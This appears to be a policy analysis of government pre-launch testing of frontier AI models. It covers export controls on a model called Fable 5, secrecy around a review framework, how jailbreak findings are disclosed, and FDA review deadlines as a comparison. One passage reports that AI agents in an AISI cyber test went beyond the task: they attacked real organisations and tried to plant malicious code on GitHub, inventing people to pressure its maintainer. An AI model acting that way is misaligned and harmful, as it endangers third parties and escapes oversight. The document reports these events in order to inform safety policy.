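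There are two main problems with applying these rules to Fable 5. First, it isn't clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user gets answers but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that a company would need to run its own copy. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't. Second, the military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons.

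Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's legal position plausible. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and that information might include a model's answer about how to carry out a cyberattack. Officials could also point to distillation, in which a foreign company asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

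Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, calling the legal basis "novel and uncertain". Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and the department had previously said that the mere possibility of access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so courts may never settle the question.

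All of these arguments would also apply before the model went on sale, so Lutnick could have sent the same letter three days before the launch. Unless Anthropic had found a way to check nationalities, it would have had to cancel the public launch or limit it to people it could vet.

### Other powers the government could use

The Commerce Department could write a rule for a whole class of models instead of sending a letter to one company. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category in the export control list. This would at least let every developer see which abilities worried the government.

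Economic sanctions are another possibility. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services under its Russia sanctions, which rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But the act protects "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify. The Harvard essay also discusses Executive Order 13873, on threats to American information technology from foreign adversaries, but it mainly covers technology coming into the country.

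The Defense Production Act gives the president power to make companies put government orders first and to collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report safety test results for their most powerful models. The act would therefore be better suited to making a company hand over test results than to stopping a release. It also gives the president powers to allocate goods and services, which an administration might argue extend to blocking a release, though that argument would be weak for a consumer chatbot.

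The Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label prevents military contractors from using a company's AI in their work for the armed forces. It can cost the company a lot of business, but it doesn't keep a model from the public.

Congress is considering a more direct power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). An evaluator's warning before a launch probably wouldn't trigger that power, because nothing catastrophic would have happened yet.

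### Voluntary testing backed by compulsory powers

Anthropic had done what developers are supposed to do under a voluntary regime. It gave the government early access, let officials attack the safeguards and told them the launch date. It still lost the model three days after launch. Other developers might reasonably ask what they gain from taking part. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models.

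So far, the opposite seems to have happened. Anthropic offered the government more access than before, and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the risk of another shutdown could have interfered with the sale. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

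This pressure can be strong even when an order is unlikely. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Suppose officials ask a developer to delay a launch by two days, and the developer expects that any order after a refusal would also last 18 days. If it cares only about the number of days lost, it should agree whenever the chance of an order is above 2/18, or about 11%. For a week's delay, the threshold is about 39%. The real thresholds are probably lower, because a sudden shutdown harms customers more than a delay does.

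Officials can therefore get short delays quite easily without issuing another order. This is useful if the finding is serious. But the developer decides whether to delay based on how likely officials are to act, not on whether they are right, so officials could get the same delay for a trivial finding.

Clear rules about when the government will act would help with this, but there were none in June. An anonymous official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, but that threshold was undefined. The remark came less than two weeks after the June order, which included a provision against mandatory licensing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. When a Republican asked about the bureau's approach, Kessler said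 he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Officials also issued the order before anyone had settled the technical dispute, about a day after Amazon's calls. Comparing Fable 5 with other models and testing a fix happened over the following two and a half weeks. Officials had some reason to hurry, since the public was already using Fable 5. Before a launch, they could ask for a delay of a few days and have CAISI run the same comparison first.

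## Who is told about the finding

When a government evaluator finds a problem before a launch, the developer usually hears first and the public last, if at all. The public knows what CAISI thought of Fable 5's safeguards only because Anthropic reported it. CAISI published nothing about them, and administration officials had already told it to stop publishing its test results. Other agencies, allied governments, rival developers, customers and investors could also use the information, but there are few public rules about what they should hear or when.

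### The developer and other agencies

CAISI and AISI report their findings to the developer in private, often while testing is still going on, so that engineers can start fixing the problem. Developers can be less sure of hearing from the intelligence agencies. Under the June order, the NSA director decides when to share classified assessments of cyber abilities with developers, according to a letter published by Senator Budd's office in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning which result worried officials, and its engineers couldn't then reproduce that result. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern.

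Other agencies can learn of a finding quickly because CAISI's agreements let them take part in the testing. Officials stopped CAISI's public reports but not this sharing within government. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with the rest of the government.

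Agencies may face limits on what they can do with a finding. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the August framework is supposed to set confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements for the government's early access to models. Because the framework's text is secret, outsiders can't tell whether an NSA analyst who finds a jailbreak is allowed to warn, say, the officials who protect the power grid.

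Developers may also have to tell the government more. On October 9, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models. But a jailbreak that a tester finds before launch might not count as an incident, and a report to the government might not reach anyone else.

### Britain and the request to test first

American and British evaluators have worked closely since 2024, so AISI could expect to see an important American model before its launch until September 2026, when that became uncertain.

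In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, saying it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

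A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official also pointed out that both companies are American, and said that testing first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 before their launches, so any such policy hadn't stopped it from doing so earlier in the year. Perhaps the Americans had tested those models first and left the British enough time.

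If AISI has to wait for US officials to finish testing, it can easily start too late. Suppose a launch is due on October 1 and US officials get the model on September 1. If they use all 30 days, AISI starts testing on launch day, and any problem it finds will be in a product people are already using. The lost findings could be important, given AISI's record with GPT-5.6, and Washington would lose a second opinion from a much better-funded body.

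The security argument reasonably supports giving American companies a model before foreign ones, since they can use the time to repair their systems. It is a much weaker argument for making AISI wait, because a small team of testers in an allied government is unlikely to attack American networks and might find the jailbreak that officials are worried about.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request and that developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with this, although the institute could have received the model after its launch. Other allies are in a weaker position. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White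 House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The European Union declined to comment.

### Rival developers, customers and investors

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on a rival's. No public rule requires an evaluator to warn the rival, and the first company has an obvious reason to keep quiet.

A series of accidents in the summer of 2026 shows why a warning could help. Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems after Irregular, a testing contractor, misconfigured a cyber evaluation. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that Irregular said the misconfiguration was the same type that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. OpenAI also reported an incident in an Irregular test that was meant to be isolated from the internet. The companies told the public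 separately. If the first company to notice had warned the others early, they could have checked their own tests, though the damage may already have happened by then.

The government has a clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, that works with AI companies to find and fix flaws in ordinary software. It relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from some of the legal risks of sharing security information. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit, notes that those protections were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed them. A senior official had said that without them the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would probably need similar protections, since a company that tells its rivals about a weakness also creates evidence that could be used against it in a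 lawsuit.

Customers normally learn about a finding at launch, if the developer mentions it in the system card. Trusted partners get access to the model earlier, but there is no public sign that they routinely get the evaluators' results too. A hospital that joins a preview to test its own network, for example, would want to know that someone had already jailbroken the model in six hours.

Investors also have no way to know whether an evaluator has just reported a serious finding, or what officials would do about it. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, so such a finding can affect a company's revenue. Protect Democracy argues that investors and other businesses are making commitments "under rules they cannot see".

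### What reaches the public

For most models, the public learns about government tests from a few lines in the developer's system card. AISI sometimes publishes its own account, but not always by launch day. It published its post about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned supply-chain attacks on September 28, which was 25 days after the model's release.

The two accounts of a test can leave different impressions even when they agree on the facts. OpenAI calls its safeguards "our most robust yet" in the introduction to the *GPT-5.6* system card, while AISI found universal jailbreaks in them in every round. Both can be true, because safeguards can be better than any before them and still fail within hours against experts with special access. But a customer who reads only the introduction will probably feel safer than one who reads AISI's results.

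OpenAI and AISI also gave different accounts when AI agents misbehaved in one of AISI's tests in July. OpenAI emphasised that its models had acted in "reduced-safeguard configurations that did not reflect ordinary deployment". AISI made the same point, but also wrote that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly" in the real world. Readers are better off with both accounts, because OpenAI has customers to reassure and AISI's job is to warn people about risks.

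Americans no longer get a second account from their government. On June 9, the day Fable 5 launched, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. Gizmodo names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of them. ABC News reports that Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped. CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November.

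Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had objected much earlier. In late June he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", and praised its published research on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI can test them without DeepSeek's help, and fear of losing a company's cooperation is a weak reason to stop publishing research on them. Concern about sensitive details could justify removing parts of a report, but it doesn't obviously justify halting all reports.

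For American models, the halt may have changed less than it seems, because NIST's May tally of CAISI's evaluations didn't include how many had found a problem. But a short public assessment from CAISI, the government's own expert, would have been very useful during the Fable 5 dispute, when officials and Anthropic were making opposite claims about the same jailbreak.

### The framework that only companies have seen

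The White House finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline and showed it to companies at a meeting on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. The June order doesn't classify the framework, so many observers expected to read it. An official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified.

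Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan describes reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it doesn't clearly define either term. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which makes the tests more realistic but also makes late findings more likely. Another reported rule would limit employees' access to a model during the review. If the rule covers the developer's own engineers, they could have trouble reproducing and fixing a problem.

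On August 7, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text of the government's AI evaluation framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. The group sued on September 1 and gives its reasons in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon sent 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) thought they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records.

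On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records it had found in those categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that this came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. It lists 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

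- The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated July 31.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages long, is the only record the government cites on the legal basis.
- The other 28 are emails to AI companies, plus one Commerce Department letter, identifying the trusted partners that could have a covered model before its release.

The emails and the letter date from June 25 to September 17. The earliest is from the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, so Sam Altman was probably right that officials were approving its customers.

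The government argues that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security" and expose companies' confidential customer lists. The argument about customer lists is fairly strong for the emails, since a spy could use a list of partners to choose targets. The case for withholding the framework is weaker, because in August an official had implied that it was unclassified, and officials had shown it to a room full of companies. The government also relies on an exemption that protects, among other things, internal deliberations, which doesn't fit a finished policy well. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6.

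If the framework's seven pages include a rule for late findings, publishing it would let other developers prepare for a review and let outsiders see whether officials followed their own procedure. Unlike publishing a jailbreak, it wouldn't help anyone attack a model. Smaller companies have a particular reason to care whether the rule is published, since they could end up competing with models that customers think of as government-approved.

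### AISI reports its own accident

AISI handled a problem of its own very differently. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had run a cyber challenge 122 times on several models, with unrestricted internet access and the developers' cyber filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in 10 of those runs went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations.

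AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. It invented several people to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had published an account by August 6, at most nine days after the discovery. Before publishing, it told GitHub, which helped clean up what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved. AISI also contacted other affected parties and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

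In the report, AISI is unusually frank about its own mistakes. It was too slow to reconsider whether newer models should have open internet access, and it had no live monitoring designed for the test. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond the intended task. Other evaluators can check their own tests for these problems.

AISI's report was easier to publish than a finding made days before a launch would be. Both models were already in use, though not in the configurations AISI tested, and the most useful details were about the test rather than a way past anyone's safeguards. AISI was also free to admit its own errors. But the report contained embarrassing information about two developers' models, and AISI said it was still working with both companies on the investigation. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a few weeks later,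 it was more likely responding to the White House's request than to the report, since it said it was coordinating with the government to expand access to partners abroad.

### The case for secrecy and the case for publicity

The best reason for secrecy is that a description of a jailbreak is close to a set of instructions. If AISI published the technique it used on GPT-5.6, people with much less skill could copy it, and variations might keep working after OpenAI had blocked the original. Car crash tests, which ABC News mentions as an example of safety testing that the US government shares with the public, don't carry this risk because their results don't help anyone cause a crash.

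Companies also choose whether to take part in testing. A developer that expects every embarrassing result to appear in the news might give evaluators less access or stop sharing models before launch. Evaluators would then find fewer problems, and the public could be less safe despite knowing more about each one.

The case for publicity is that outsiders can't judge a decision to launch if they don't know what the evaluator found. They can't tell whether the developer ignored a serious problem, or whether officials exaggerated a small one to punish a company they dislike. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit in Washington, said of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan wants to put oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Protect Democracy argues that if the rules are secret,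 outsiders can't examine a release until it is too late to make a difference.

### Publishing the severity without the method

An evaluator could publicly report that it found a problem and how serious it was, but keep the technique private. Whether this satisfies both sides depends on which details the evaluator publishes.

| Detail published | What outsiders can check | What an attacker gains |
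|---|---|---|
| Whether the jailbreak is universal, and for which subject | Whether launching fits the developer's own policy | Little, since AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested |
| Hours of expert work it took | Whether safeguards are improving | Some help in choosing the weakest model |
| Whether the evaluator retested the fix, and for how long | Whether the developer launched with an unverified fix | A hint that the attack may still work |
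| The prompts and technique | Whether the evaluator's rating is right | A working attack |

GPT-5.5 is a fair test of the idea, because most of the information in the first three rows became public, including AISI's failure to check the final fix. As far as is publicly known, the disclosure didn't help anyone repeat the attack. OpenAI also kept working with AISI on GPT-5.6, which is evidence, though from only one case, against the fear that developers will stop working with evaluators who publish anything unflattering.

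It also gave critics something specific to examine. *Transformer*'s criticism of the launch relied on the failed retest. Without that detail, readers would reasonably have assumed that AISI had checked the final safeguards.

In the Fable 5 case, the public would have learned from a published severity rating whether the evaluator agreed with officials or with Anthropic, but not whether the evaluator was right. Katie Moussouris's public account of Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shown her privately, helped most. Its weakness is that Anthropic chose her as the reviewer. An evaluator could instead give the full method to an outside expert chosen by neither the developer nor the White House, and publish the expert's opinion with the rating.

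The riskiest detail to disclose is that a fix hasn't been verified, particularly on launch day, when attackers first get the model. The evaluator could withhold that detail for a few weeks while the developer finishes the repair, much as software researchers give companies a deadline before disclosing a flaw. This protects users from copycat attacks, but customers would spend those weeks relying on safeguards that had not been independently checked. If the problem is a universal jailbreak in a very capable model, it would be better to delay the launch than to delay disclosure.

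Evaluators would also need to publish a notice for every model they test, even when they find nothing. If developers could veto notices, they would mostly veto the bad ones, and readers would have to guess why a notice was missing. The US Food and Drug Administration now publishes its letters rejecting new drugs. Companies used to be able to keep these letters private or describe them in their own words. AISI could ask for routine notices in its agreements with developers. CAISI would first need White House permission to publish again.

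## Late findings in drug approval

A drug company can't launch on schedule and deal with a late finding afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug as "safe and effective" before anyone can sell it, as Tabarrok explains in *An FDA Report Card*. The company has to provide the evidence, generally from at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. It must then wait for the FDA's answer, whereas an AI developer can launch without one from CAISI.

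That gives the FDA a lot of power over timing, and for decades critics complained that it was too slow. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which lets the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that the agency took on deadlines in return, after two decades without them.

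### The review clock

Congress renews the law every five years. The current version expires on September 30, 2027, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association. The FDA negotiates the details with industry and publishes them in a "goals letter". The current letter is *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*.

For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Both periods start 60 days after the company applies. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments or that treat a condition with no satisfactory alternative.

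| Step | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| Letter about problems seen at first reading | Day 74 | Day 74 |
| Late-cycle meeting, if no outside committee will discuss the drug | By month 9 | By month 6 |
| Inspections finished | By month 10 | By month 6 |
| Goal date for a decision | Month 12 | Month 8 |

(The table counts from the day the company applies.)

Much of this schedule is designed to reveal problems early. At least two months before applying, the company is supposed to meet the FDA and agree on what a complete application will contain. If the company then leaves something out, the FDA can refuse to start the review. Around the middle of the review, FDA staff call the company to describe any significant issues and major safety concerns they have found.

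The late-cycle meeting is more formal. The official who will sign the decision attends, and the company normally gets a memo listing the substantive problems at least 10 days beforehand. Inspections have a separate deadline so that the company has two months to fix whatever the inspectors find.

Late surprises are still possible. The FDA promises to tell the company at each meeting what its reviewers have found so far, but they may find something else the following week.

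### When the problem comes late

If the company can address the problem with substantial new evidence, such as another safety study or a major reanalysis of an old one, it can submit a "major amendment". The FDA may then move the goal date back by three months. It can do this only once per review, and is supposed to only when the new material could resolve the problem and lead to approval in that review. Reviewers can't use the extension just to get more time.

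If the FDA decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter. According to the FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, the letter describes the specific deficiencies and may recommend ways to address them. The company can then resubmit. The FDA aims to review a minor ("class 1") resubmission within two months and a more substantial ("class 2") one within six.

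The FDA can meet its deadline by rejecting a drug, because a rejection letter counts as a decision. If the agency misses the deadline, the company still can't sell the drug.

A company that thinks the FDA is wrong can appeal or ask for a meeting. It should first take the dispute to the official who signed the decision, then, if necessary, to each higher level in turn. The FDA aims to answer 90% of written appeals within 30 days. The official can answer with a plan to get more data or consult an outside committee, and then has another 30 days to respond once the information arrives. An official who denies an appeal should explain why and tell the company what might change the decision.

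These appeals all stay inside the FDA, which is a weakness if the company thinks the whole agency has treated it unfairly. But the company knows whom to contact and when to expect an answer, whereas Anthropic knew neither when officials called about Fable 5.

### RP1: two rejections, then approval

RP1 is a modified herpes virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours, where it kills cancer cells and provokes an immune response. Its developer, Replimune, wanted to sell it for use with nivolumab, an existing immunotherapy, in patients whose advanced melanoma had got worse despite treatment with drugs like nivolumab.

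Replimune's main evidence came from IGNYTE, a trial in which every patient received both RP1 and nivolumab. A "single-arm" trial like this is faster than one with a comparison group and easier to justify when patients have few other options. But the lack of a comparison group makes it harder to tell how the patients would have done without RP1, or how much of the benefit came from nivolumab.

On July 22, 2025, Replimune announced that the FDA had declined to approve RP1. The agency wrote that the IGNYTE trial was not "an adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation" and that the patients were too varied for it to evaluate the results properly (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). Replimune's chief executive, Sushil Patel, said that the FDA had not raised these issues in its mid-cycle and late-cycle reviews, and that the two sides had agreed on the design of a further trial to confirm the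 results (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025).

According to Oncology Pipeline's *Replimune's fight with the FDA deepens*, the company says the FDA did not object to an application that relied on IGNYTE when they met in September 2024, before the company applied. Both sides could be describing the meeting honestly, because the FDA can accept an application for review without agreeing that the evidence is good enough. Still, the FDA could have seen from the start that the trial had no comparison group. If Patel is right, the meetings should prevent this kind of surprise.

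Replimune couldn't have added a comparison group to a finished trial between the mid-cycle call and the goal date, so a warning at that call would have come too late. The company could have run a different trial if the FDA had objected before the original one began.

Some of the trial's investigators asked the FDA commissioner to reconsider. Dermatology Times (2025) reported that Replimune resubmitted with more data and analyses, and that the FDA treated this as a class 2 resubmission with a goal date of April 10, 2026. In April the FDA rejected RP1 again.

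The FDA objected that the IGNYTE trial had departed from the standard rules for measuring whether tumours shrink. Some patients had also had surgical procedures that could confuse the results, since a tumour looks smaller after a surgeon removes part of it, even if the drug has not worked. Replimune replied that biopsies and surgery had not affected the outcomes, and that injected and uninjected tumours had responded similarly.

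Replimune had also offered early results from its confirmatory trial, IGNYTE-3, to help show what each treatment contributed. The company says it asked the FDA for feedback on this proposal and got no reply, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review. After the second rejection, it cut jobs and substantially scaled back its American manufacturing.

Then the FDA's leadership changed. Replimune said the agency had become more collaborative, and the company applied for a third time in June. According to Dermatology Times, the FDA classified this as a class 1 resubmission, so the review would take two months instead of six. The agency set a goal date of August 2.

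The FDA's scientists were still unconvinced. In documents for a meeting of outside advisers, they suggested that Replimune's statistical method had inflated the response rate, and the company's shares fell by about 38% (Carey, *Replimune’s rollercoaster*). On July 30 the advisers voted 10 to 3 that the results could be evaluated and were clinically meaningful (Carey, *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*), although the scientists still had concerns (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*).

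The FDA approved RP1 on August 6, four days after the goal date and just over a year after the first rejection. FDA (2026) said that one in four patients had responded, for a median of nearly 14 months. The agency had also considered input from doctors and patient advocates who stressed how urgently these patients needed options.

The approval still relied on IGNYTE, the trial that the FDA had called inadequate a year earlier. Replimune had added analyses, but the people judging the evidence and the amount of uncertainty they would accept seem to have changed more than the evidence itself. One could see this as outside experts correcting an overly strict agency, or as new leaders giving in to pressure. Both readings have some merit, and the vote and the approval don't settle which is closer to the truth.

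Better evidence should arrive in late 2027 from IGNYTE-3, a trial that compares the combination with other treatments, as Gardner explains in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*. RP1 has an "accelerated" approval, so Replimune can keep selling it only if the trial succeeds.

Withdrawing such an approval can take years. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and revoked that approval in 2011, after a later trial failed to show that it extended patients' lives. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market from 2011 until the FDA withdrew it in 2023 for lack of benefit, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*.

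### Whether deadlines make decisions worse

A reviewer with a week left might approve a drug that they would have questioned with another month. In a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They found that 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

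The FDA said it couldn't replicate the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

In July 2008 Carpenter acknowledged errors, including four or five missing warnings, but said the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch" too. The corrected rates were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Only 28% of these drugs were near-deadline approvals, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority", though the two sides may have been counting different things.

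The corrected gap is still large, but it depends on so few drugs that a handful of warnings was worth arguing over. The percentages imply that about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others had problems. If five more of the others had received a warning, their rate would have risen to about 7%, and the near-deadline drugs would have looked twice as risky instead of three times.

Carpenter and a different group of colleagues returned to the question in 2012, first showing that deadlines affect when the FDA decides. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the approval rate in month six was about eight times the rate in month four. By month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadline existed, approvals did not peak at six months.

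They then followed 337 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 to 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. These estimates are imprecise. The paper's standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the last steps of a review, writing the label and consulting outside advisers, suffer most. In 2003, FDA staff told government inspectors that they rushed to finish labels. The evidence on advisers is weaker. Drugs reviewed under the deadline system were less likely to go to an advisory committee than earlier drugs, but the evidence that this was especially true of near-deadline drugs was statistically significant in only one of two models.

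In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 paper contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also written the agency's reply to the 2008 study.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. If reviewers approve the easy ones early and argue about the hard ones until the deadline, drugs approved near the deadline will have more problems even if nobody rushes. The 2012 paper adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but it couldn't measure how worried the reviewers were.

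*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a later study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, also found that drugs approved near the deadline had safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest. Speed alone therefore doesn't seem to cause safety problems, though we would see the same pattern if the fastest reviews were of the most straightforward drugs.

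Dates that have nothing to do with a particular drug make a better test. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, although no rule requires it. The December surges account for about 20% of approvals, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), whereas an even spread would put about 8% in each month. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The more likely explanation seems to be that regulators hurry to finish pending reviews, though they might instead save their most doubtful cases for the end of the year.

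Together, the studies make it fairly likely that deadline pressure leads to some worse approvals, but they don't reliably estimate how many. Deadlines may still be worth having, since patients can die while waiting for a good drug. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may do more good than harm.

This pressure could be worse for AI evaluators. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can meet the deadline by recommending rejection, which leaves the company to do more work. A CAISI tester who is still unsure on the last day of the 30-day window can say so, but the developer can launch anyway.

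### Publishing the reasons for a rejection

While the FDA kept its rejection letters private, companies left much of their content out of public announcements. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Lurie and other FDA researchers compared 61 of the confidential letters with the companies' announcements, which included only about 14% of the FDA's statements about what was wrong. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

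The 14% figure overstates the problem, because a company doesn't need to list every minor complaint about its paperwork, but leaving out the deaths is much harder to excuse.

*FDA Publishes More Than 200 Complete Response Letters* (Hollan, 2025) reports that the FDA's new leaders made a similar complaint in July 2025, saying that companies had misled people about why their drugs were rejected. That month, the agency published more than 200 rejection letters under the slogan "radical transparency". All were for drugs it later approved, and most were already public, as Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*.

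The second batch, released on September 4, 2025, was a bigger change. Its 89 letters were the first the FDA had published about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. Wicks and Butler write in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the agency also promised to publish new letters promptly.

The FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing the letters. It argues that publishing them helps other companies avoid the same mistakes and gives patients and investors a fuller account than a press release. Both reasons would also apply to AI testing.

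In the RP1 case, publication let outsiders compare the FDA's criticisms with Replimune's replies in some detail, which nobody could do with the government's case against Fable 5. But a letter that lists deficiencies doesn't show whether staff had mentioned them at a meeting months earlier. To settle that, the FDA would also have to publish its meeting records.

### What would carry over to AI testing

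The FDA's extendable review clock would be easy to copy. Its three-month extension adds 30% to a standard 10-month review. The same percentage would add nine days to the 30-day window for AI models, enough for one round of repair and retesting if a round takes five working days. In a priority review the extension adds 50%, which would add 15 days to the AI window, enough for two rounds.

The FDA's conditions are worth copying too. If officials could extend the window only once, and only when the developer had a plausible fix to test, they couldn't hold a model back indefinitely just because it made them nervous. OpenAI had no such assurance during the GPT-5.6 preview. The developer would also benefit from knowing when the wait would end.

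Written reasons would help at least as much. An evaluator could send the developer a letter describing the problem, how serious it is and what evidence would show that it had been fixed. Engineers could work from the letter, and if the developer appealed, a more senior official would have something specific to review. Thirty days is far too long for an appeal when the launch is next week, but two or three days might be enough. CAISI and AISI could write all of this into their agreements without a new law.

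The legal bar on sales is harder to copy by agreement, and the rest of the FDA's system depends on it. Without it, a fixed review period could make a developer bolder, because the company could tell the public that the government had 30 days to review the model.

The FDA also has decades of experience with what makes a good trial. Companies know in advance that they will probably need a comparison group, and that they should choose their measure of success before they see the results. Experts can still disagree about whether to make an exception, as they did over RP1. AI evaluators have far fewer established standards. They haven't even agreed on how many hours safeguards must resist attack.

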